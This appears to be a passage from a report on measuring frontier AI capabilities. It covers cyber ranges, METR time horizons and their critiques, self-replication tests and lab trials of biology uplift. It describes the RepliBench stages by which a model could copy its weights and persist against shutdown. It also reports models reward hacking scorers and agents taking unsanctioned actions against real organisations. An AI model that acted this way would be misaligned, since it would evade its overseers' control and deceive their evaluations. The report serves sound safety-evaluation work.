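Independent work gives similar results. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested models against tasks with the help of ten security professionals. It found that the length of task models could complete had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks, leaving out Mythos Preview. These studies use different tasks, and Lyptus reports horizons at 50% success rather than 80%, so their figures aren't directly comparable. In all of them, though,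 task length has recently doubled about every four to six months.

The level of the horizon is much less certain than its growth. By May 2026 AISI's suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them. The limit keeps the models' scores comparable over time but reduces their performance. Some of the measured progress may also come from newer models needing fewer tokens for the same task, which is a gain in efficiency more than in skill.

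The token limit could also understate how much newer models have improved. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models usually get further than older ones when the token budget is large. It allowed up to 50 million tokens on each of its 71 capture-the-flag tasks, 20 times the limit used to estimate the time horizon.

### Saturation and the newer tests

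The AISI suite was one of several cyber tests that the best models outgrew. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, reports that David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said his company's AI agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 his team considered those tests "totally saturated" and "useless". Armadin sells AI-driven attack testing, so it has an interest in saying this, but AISI's results support the broad claim. "The Last Ones" was first solved in April 2026 and "Cooling Tower" in May. By July, the leading American models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", which left little room to separate them.

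A saturated test can still be useful for measuring weaker models. AISI used both its short tasks and its cyber range, "The Last Ones", to estimate how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on the short tasks, and got as far on the range as a model released almost seven months earlier. A developer can also use an easy test to show that a small model is well below the frontier. But safety decisions depend most on the strongest models, which need harder tests.

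Evaluators have turned to exploit development, among other areas. Models could still score higher on ExploitGym and ExploitBench, particularly at the level of full control. Governments are also moving some tests out of public view. Constantin reports that US agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking the most advanced models. Secrecy keeps a test out of training data, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the tasks for the kinds of errors that audits found in public coding benchmarks.

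AISI has also been building new ranges. In April it announced plans for ranges with active monitoring, software that detects intrusions on individual machines, and real-time incident response. It also plans to track how AI-assisted searches for vulnerabilities and authorised attack tests perform on real systems. Later in the year, AISI compared an existing range with a new one across 122 runs with seven models. It gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Some agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

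On the older ranges, which have no defenders, a model that tries everything until something works scores as well as one that proceeds quietly. Defenders on a monitored network may shut out the first model after a few steps. The same models could therefore score much lower on defended ranges, and they might rank differently.

### Benchmark scores as warning levels

Some evaluators have tied a warning level to a benchmark score. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses two such levels. A "red line" marks an intolerable risk, and a model that crosses it should not be developed or deployed further until its makers have reduced the risk. A "yellow line" is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. The laboratory set its yellow line for cyber-offence on Cybench, tested 18 models available by 10 July 2025, and found that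 none had crossed it.

Gekker and colleagues argue that a capability threshold should be reasonably easy to measure, that experts should be able to agree on whether a model has passed it, and that passing it should make the threat more likely. A Cybench score does well on the first two criteria, because anyone can run the 40 exercises and compare the result with the threshold. But with so few exercises, a score near the threshold is ambiguous, and a warning level needs to specify the harness and the number of attempts.

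A Cybench threshold is only weakly connected to a threat, because Cybench leaves out so much of a real attack. Gekker and colleagues instead start from the harm and derive a threshold from it. In their example, an official worries that software developers who work at a power plant or other critical facility could use AI to attack it. These insiders already know the systems and can write code, so the test should focus on what they lack. One suitable threshold is the ability to spread through the facility's network with a high probability of evading standard security software. This is closer to the feared attack than a Cybench score is, but it is harder to measure and helps little in assessing other threats.

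The finding that no model had crossed the yellow line also depends on which models the laboratory tested. It tested OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 but not the larger o3 and Claude Opus 4, which were both available before the cut-off. Nine months later, Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones". Even a well-placed warning level can give little notice if evaluators don't test the strongest models or wait too long to test new ones.

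The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies the first open-weight model from the American AI company Reflection, treats success on cyber tests as only a proxy for real operations. Siddik warns that cyber benchmarks are not comparable with one another and don't estimate the real-world risk of autonomous attacks.

The two positions are compatible if a warning level only triggers further work. A proxy can serve that purpose because an unnecessary check does less harm than a missed danger. A Cybench score above the warning level should then lead to tests on a defended range, and perhaps to restricted access in the meantime. A score on either side of that level would not settle whether the model is dangerous.

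A developer who discounts a high score because the test is only a proxy must discount a low score for the same reason. This matters most for open-weight models such as Beam. Once the weights are public, users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw the model if stronger evidence later shows that it is dangerous.

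## Timed tasks as a measure of autonomous action

A model that can work alone for a long time could cause harm in many fields, so a test of autonomy has to cover more than one skill. METR measures autonomy by task length, meaning how long a task takes a skilled person. It chose length because AI agents seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than performing any single step. A task that takes a person a day usually involves many steps, which the model must complete without help. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced this measure, called the time horizon, and AISI later applied it to hacking.

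### From tasks to a time horizon

METR starts by choosing tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result as a success or failure. The suite METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks: 66 very short software tasks, 157 tasks from the HCAST collection, and five machine-learning research problems from the RE-Bench set.

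METR then pays skilled people to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If two people succeed, one in an hour and the other in four, the task's length is two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR used an expert's estimate instead, because too few people succeeded or it had no valid times (Nguyen and Fithian, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026).

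METR then gives the model a harness, tunes the harness on a small, separate set of tasks, and does about six independent runs on each task in the main set. Each run ends in a pass or a fail.

Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where p is the chance of success, t the time the task takes a person, h the model's 50% time horizon and β the slope, which determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. This is the formula from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty of the task. METR looks for the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that near-copies don't dominate the result.

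When t equals h, p is 50%. The length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, h₈₀, follows from the same curve:

log₂(h / h₈₀) = ln 4 / β ≈ 1.39 / β

On the original suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times the 80% horizon, or 3.42 doublings, so β is 1.39 / 3.42, about 0.41 per doubling. An eight-hour task is 0.73 doublings longer than 289 minutes, so the predicted success rate is 1 / (1 + e^(0.41 × 0.73)), or about 43%.

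The predicted success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. By the same formula, Opus 4.5 would succeed on 63% of two-hour tasks and 33% of 16-hour tasks, so it would fail many tasks shorter than its 50% horizon and complete many longer ones. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work unattended. When a model completes a task, it usually does so several times faster than a person.

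A 50% success rate could mean that a model has an even chance on every task or that it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Actual results fall between these extremes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to the model's horizon, OpenAI's GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task ended the same way in 83% of cases, while about 60% would be expected if the runs were independent.

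How much danger a time horizon implies depends partly on whether repeated attempts help. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, someone who can try ten times will almost certainly succeed, but trying again doesn't help on a task the model always fails. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that repeated runs can show how the risk of failure builds up within a task, which the time-horizon curve can't.

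### From a 170-task suite to week-long tasks

The first version of METR's time horizon estimates, in March 2025, used about 170 tasks and showed that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1 and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models from the first version. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320. The doubling time was 196 days measured from 2019 and 89 days measured from 2024.

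The new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error. This is weaker support than it appears, because the two versions share 155 tasks.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. By May the task suite had reached the limit of what it could reliably measure. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 16 hours or more, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

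METR published an updated chart on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite, as well as more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the horizon is still growing exponentially and now doubles about every 3.6 months. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can reportedly finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

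A doubling time of seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, while one of 3.6 months multiplies it by ten. The newest doubling time is longer than the 89 days that METR reported in January, but that doesn't establish a slowdown, because METR made the January estimate with different tasks and before it corrected the curve fitting.

Planning depends heavily on whether the time horizon doubles every seven months or every 3.6. METR's original trend, based on the slower rate, reached a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. A model that can already do 40-hour tasks would be about two doublings away, or seven to eight months at the recent, faster rate. Reaching that horizon would not by itself show that a model could do a person's job for a month. METR notes that its tasks were self-contained and that none involved an exchange with a person over several turns, whereas most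 month-long projects require people to work together.

### Work that needs judgment

A program can check whether code runs more easily than whether a research question is worth asking. Developers train models heavily on work that can be checked automatically, so a suite of such work may favour the models. The November update therefore included tasks that depend on judgment and give little quick feedback.

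In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Accounts of the first task are hard to reconcile. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. A design could perhaps be competent enough to reach the bar without being useful to METR, but neither source explains this. Both report that models do worse at judgment than at coding, and Newsroom America's account suggests that judgment is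 improving too.

These ratings don't give a doubling time, because a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" doesn't correspond to a number of hours. The raters' standards may also differ from those of other experts. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

METR has also tried a graded measure, the expenditure horizon, which compares how much improvement a person and a model achieve for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial that used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%.

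The expenditure horizon is the budget at which a person and a model do equally well, and METR's estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. The models started from code that many people had already improved, so few easy gains remained. METR also calls its estimate of the cost of the human work very uncertain. Despite these limits, the trial tests whether a model keeps finding improvements as the budget grows, which a pass-or-fail task does not.

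### How far an estimate can move

METR's time horizon estimates are least certain for the strongest models. Its 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6, it was 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and by 2026 it had few of them.

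Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and none longer than 30 hours. Only five of those 31 lengths are supported by measured human times, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. METR calculated in March 2026 that 80% of its estimated lengths are within a factor of four of the true value. A task listed at 16 hours might therefore take a typical tester from four to 64 hours, and one estimate in five would be off by more than that.

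METR's March analysis also shows how the result for Opus 4.6 changes under other reasonable choices. The figure for a shared slope is approximate.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| One slope shared by all models | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the same correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

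All of these values are inside the published interval, but most of the changes lower the estimate. The shared slope is the best candidate to replace the standard method because it predicted results on unseen families of tasks better than any other curve METR tried.

Failures on easy tasks can lengthen a model's 50% time horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. These failures flatten the fitted curve, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered record was strictly better. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

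A few tasks can also have a large effect on a model's horizon. The drop on private tasks came almost entirely from RE-Bench, whose five problems are public. Opus 4.6 did much better on them than Opus 4.5, and succeeded at one every time, while Opus 4.5 never did. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the tasks, and METR found no sign of memorised answers in simple checks. The RE-Bench problems are about optimisation, and METR notes that Opus 4.6 seems to do particularly well on such problems in general. METR suspects that the drop simply reflects the influence of these few tasks.

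METR's horizon estimates depend partly on its choice of a logistic curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a public collection of mathematical programming problems and compared the logistic curve with one on which success decays exponentially with the time a task takes humans. The two curves ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. The choice has more effect on the 80% horizon. METR's fit gives Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. If success decayed exponentially, the same 50% horizon would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes.

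Cheating is another source of uncertainty. Some models reward hack, meaning they get a passing score by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the task. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, and people then review those runs and correct the scores. In June 2026, METR gave three different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the cheating, and it did not consider the figures robust.

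The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, of which four succeed honestly, three fail, and three pass by cheating. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator drops those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. With the slope of Opus 4.5, these rates correspond to horizons of about 8, 26 and 68 hours.

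An evaluator can count a run in which the model cheated as a failure, count it as a success, or drop it, and none of these rules is clearly right. Counting the run as a failure may understate the model's capability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Dropping it could bias the sample if models cheat mostly on tasks they find hard. To find out whether the model can do the task honestly, the evaluator would have to close the loophole and run the task again.

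### Equal multiples of time are not equal steps in difficulty

METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so a rise from three minutes to 30 looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the two are equally hard for AI models. They reanalysed METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 models, with the equation

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

where α is the model's ability and f converts the time a person needs into the difficulty of the task for an AI model. METR's method assumes that f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it bend.

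They found that f, which relates the time a task takes a person to its difficulty for a model, is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is therefore little harder for a model than one that takes three. Moving from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks took a much smaller gain in ability than moving from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks.

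To check that the bend was real, they divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their curves did better than the straight line on all 12 measures. The improvement came largely from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes. All the curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the reanalysis barely changes the recent horizons.

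Lee gives time horizons of four minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024). Most of that tenfold rise was in the flat region, so ability improved less than the chart suggests. The later rise from 40 minutes to several hours was in the steeper region, so ability would have grown faster in that period even if the doubling time had stayed constant throughout.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' abilities (α) without converting them into time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of the models' relative ability on these tasks, even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

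The relationship may not stay straight for tasks longer than 30 hours. If it is flat between one week and one month, the horizon would rise sharply with little gain in ability, and if it is steep there, the horizon would rise only slightly even with a large gain. This is a reason for caution about the November update, which relies on longer tasks.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues more generally that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as a thermometer does when each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. Lewis concludes that claims that AI is "improving exponentially" describe the measure and not the capability. Even if he is right, the time horizon can still show that one model is more able than another, or that a model can now do a particular kind of task, which is often enough for a safety decision.

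*How to game the METR plot* goes further and suggests that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic curve. It argues that a new model that solves one more task will land on the trend line, especially since METR mostly adds models it expects to advance the frontier. The reanalysis counts against the strong version of this claim. The fit does not use release dates, and Nguyen and Fithian accept the exponential growth as an empirical finding. Over the whole period, the horizon has risen from seconds to hours, far more than one additional task per model could produce. The criticism is more convincing near the top of the suite, where a few tasks can shift the estimate by hours.

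### Unrealistic tasks and a selected group of testers

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers or threaten humanity. His main complaints are that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers.

METR itself describes several limits of the tasks. A program has to be able to score every task, which excludes work with open-ended goals. No task involves cooperating or competing with other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes severely.

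METR has found that its results depend on the type of task and how it is scored. Models did worse on messier tasks in its original study, and their performance dropped substantially in later work when METR judged results as a whole instead of scoring them automatically. When METR applied the method to other fields, the time horizon for visual computer use was 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. METR also cautions that a model's 50% time horizon doesn't mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to it.

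Evidence from companies supports Witkin on this point. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate the length of research tasks that models can do in practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a 46% success rate on the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March.

How well METR's tidy tasks represent dangerous work depends on the threat. A program that breaks into a computer either works or doesn't, and the attacker finds out at once, so the tasks resemble this kind of work fairly closely. They are a poor guide to a long campaign in which a model must judge whom to trust, avoid attention and recover from mistakes that have lasting consequences.

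Witkin's second complaint is about the testers. METR describes them as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities, so they are a selected group. A typical task had about four attempts, and METR concedes that tasks with measured times have few attempts.

METR's estimates of task length could be biased in either direction. Top engineers, such as those at AI companies, and people who already knew the code would be faster than METR's testers. But METR ignores failed attempts, and including them would raise the estimates, since someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would also raise the estimates, by about 25%.

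METR replies that such errors hardly affect the growth rate. If every task takes a typical professional twice as long as METR's testers, every model's horizon doubles, but the time between doublings stays the same. Errors that grow with task length do change the growth rate, but only slightly when task lengths vary widely. The longest of METR's original tasks took about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. If the measured times were exact for the shortest tasks and twice the true value for the longest, with the error growing steadily in between, a doubling time of 7 months would become about 7.5 months.

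This reply is much less convincing for the recent trend. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that most of the longer tasks lack measured human times, so a systematic error in the estimated times could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Suppose the horizon appears to rise from two hours to 16 in a year, which is three doublings, or one every four months. If METR has overestimated the human times for the longest tasks by a factor of two, and its times for the two-hour tasks are correct, the true rise is to eight hours and the doubling time is six months.

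Witkin is therefore right that the chart can't support direct predictions about jobs or catastrophe. The chart is still informative, because the models progressed from tasks that take people seconds to tasks of the same kind that take hours, and no plausible bias in the testers could account for a change that large.

### Components of self-replication

The time horizon doesn't indicate whether a model could carry out any particular dangerous project. AISI has tested models on one such project, self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running without permission. A model that could do this might survive its developer's attempt to shut it down.

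AISI's RepliBench, published in 2025, divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, getting the model's weights out of where they are stored, setting up a copy elsewhere, and keeping it running. AISI tested five models on 20 families of tasks. The models could rent servers from cloud companies and copy weights past simple security, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. AISI concluded that these models did not pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

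The best of the five, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 15 of AISI's 20 families, and nine when AISI counted only the hardest version of each task. To pass, a model needed a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A model can pass by succeeding on only 7% of attempts, whereas METR's horizon requires success on half.

The lower standard is reasonable for a threat in which failed attempts have no consequences. A model with a 50% chance of completing each of the four parts within ten attempts has a 6% chance of completing the whole chain. If it gets only one attempt at each part, with a 7% chance of success each time, the probability falls to about one in 40,000. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether anyone would notice the early failures and stop the model, which testing each part separately can't measure.

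Self-replication tests can also reveal obstacles that task length does not reflect. A person with a passport may pass an identity check in minutes, which would make it a very short task on METR's scale, but a model with a time horizon of many hours might still fail it. Once a model can get past the check, perhaps with a human accomplice, its ability to complete long technical tasks matters much more.

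The published results are too old to rule anything out for the models of late 2026. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025. In a later review of trends, AISI reported that success on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. A current assessment would have to repeat the steps that earlier models failed and then test the whole sequence in a closed environment.

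## Laboratory and novice trials in biology

A model can attack a practice network by itself, but it can't physically do laboratory work, so the main concern in biology is that it will help people do work they couldn't otherwise do. Evaluators can question the model, which is quick and cheap, or watch people try to use it in a laboratory, which takes months. The one large laboratory trial found that models helped people much less than most experts had expected.

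### Written tests

WMDP is the simplest of the well-known written tests. It consists of four-option questions about knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. LAB-Bench covers everyday research skills, such as reading figures and finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, consists of questions about why an experiment has gone wrong and what to do about it. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes VCT as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge and not of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

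Experts averaged 22% on VCT, and the latest models score between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Reflection places its open-weight model Beam among the best on the text-only part of the test, where experts scored 21.1%. (Sources differ on the size of the full test. Hindustan Times gives 322 questions and Reflection 279.)

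The experts' score of 22% looks worse than it is because a question counts as correct only if every part of the answer is right. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a format in which each question lists four to ten statements and the test-taker must pick out all the true ones. Someone who judges each of six statements correctly 78% of the time, independently, gets the whole question right only 23% of the time. A score of 60% would require about 92% accuracy per statement. The models do lead the experts, but by less on individual statements than on whole questions.

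Models don't outscore experts on every test. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 43.8% on ProtocolQA, the part of LAB-Bench about laboratory instructions, against an expert baseline of 54%.

Answering a question correctly is also only part of doing an experiment, because a person in a laboratory must first identify the problem and find the relevant facts without help. Newer tests try to include some of this work. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench* (a different test from LAB-Bench), gave AI agents the records of a real laboratory up to a decision and asked them to choose the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the scoring criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The test has only 20 tasks, and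 each agent tried each task once. The scoring criteria are based on the laboratory's actual decisions, so an agent may lose points for a different but sensible choice.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a 100-task benchmark that uses raw experimental data for a similar reason. Older benchmarks use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, which may be less ambiguous than what people see in the lab. Even these newer tests don't require anyone to carry out an experiment.

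### 153 novices in a laboratory

From June to August 2025, Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

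Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no technical instructions. Participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence, which modeled the laboratory work of producing a virus, using a harmless one. Assessors checked each sample without knowing which group it came from. The main outcome, which the team registered in advance, was completion of all three core tasks.

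Four people in the model group completed the core sequence, and five in the internet group did. The figures for single tasks in the table come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Whole core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| First core task | 69% | 55% |
| Second core task | 16% | 18% |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% |
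| Warm-up task | 82% | 78% |
| Extension task | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The first core task came closest, with a one-sided p-value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the model group and 63% of the internet group passed that task, and this difference was significant. This subgroup result is weaker evidence than a result for all 153 participants, because having a model may affect who keeps attending.

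Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group on 21 of them. Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17. The model group also passed the first core task about six days earlier. The models probably helped somewhat, but not enough to show up in the number of people who finished.

### What the null result can exclude

With four completions in one group and five in the other, the trial had too few to estimate the ratio between their completion rates precisely. The observed ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the models could have cut the completion rate by about three quarters or raised it to more than two and a half times what it would have been without them.

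The trial gives more information about absolute rates. The 95% Wilson interval for four completions among 77 people runs from 2% to 13%. For the difference between the groups, Newcombe's standard method for comparing two proportions gives an interval from 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 7 points in favour of the model group.

This excludes the effect that most forecasters expected. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast of the completion rate was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the model group. If the true rate with models had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer completions would have been about one in a million. Superforecasters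 came closest, with 8% and 16%, but even at 16% the chance would have been about 0.4%. The virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, with 30% and 40%.

The trial doesn't rule out a doubling of the completion rate, for instance from 4% to 8%. Among 1,000 novices with the same equipment, that would mean 40 more people who could do the work. Hong and colleagues had planned for 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting an effect that exists, on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. Far fewer people finished, and using the internet group's actual completion rate of 6.6%, they calculate that the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 (a completion rate of about 12% in the model group) and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3 (about 17%).

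By a simple approximation, a trial of this size has the customary 80% chance of detecting an effect only if models at least triple the completion rate, from 6.6% to about 20%. Detecting a doubling with the same probability would have required about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as the trial had.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimate that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range under the statistical model. They put the probability that language models helped at all at 85.5%. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they registered in advance.

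The 1.42-fold uplift applies to a single task. For the whole sequence of three core tasks, the pooled model's estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the uplifts would give 1.42³, or about 2.9, if each task had the same uplift and the tasks were independent. They weren't, since participants had to pass the first core task before trying the third, and the same able people probably tend to succeed at several. A modest uplift per task could still become a large one over a long project, which is a reason not to quote the 1.4-fold figure as the uplift for making a virus.

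The trial also left out several parts of a real project. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. A real attempt would therefore be harder, with or without a model. It is unclear how including the missing parts would change the uplift, because models might help with them more or less than they helped with the tasks in the trial.

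### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

One explanation for the small effect is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. This explanation fits the findings that both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model and that people who used the models more did no better on the first core task.

Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. According to Hindustan Times, Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Novices often can't spot such errors, though a virologist might. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in tests such as VCT, using technical terms that a novice may not know to use.

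*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans), a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND, looked for such errors in the transcripts and laboratory notebooks. It concentrated on the second core task, which begins with choosing materials, a step that a person can do entirely on a computer. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials requested the right ones, but only 12 went on to finish the task, so hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle.

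Many of the 56, however, had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted 33 people who used the right materials in their last attempt, 29 of whom also used a method that could work. So among people who began the hands-on work with a workable plan, 12 of 29 (41%) succeeded, compared with 12 of all 56 (21%).

If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 people, or 32% of the model group, would have finished the task, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because people who made good choices may also have been better in the laboratory. But it shows that better advice alone could have changed the result for this task.

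Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts. They expect a new trial to find greater uplift. This prediction is reasonable but still needs testing, because even the 29 people with a workable plan failed more often than they succeeded.

### Trials on screen and on paper

Controlled studies without laboratory work mostly find larger effects. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 biology novices difficult questions and computing tasks from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Forty-seven had backgrounds in science or engineering and were randomly assigned to work with or without language models. The other ten alternated between the two conditions from task to task. The models included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

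Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets. The table gives some of the average scores. HPCT and MBCT test practical knowledge about human pathogens and molecular biology. For models alone, the HPCT score is an average across models.

| | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts without models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| HPCT | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% |
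| MBCT | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |

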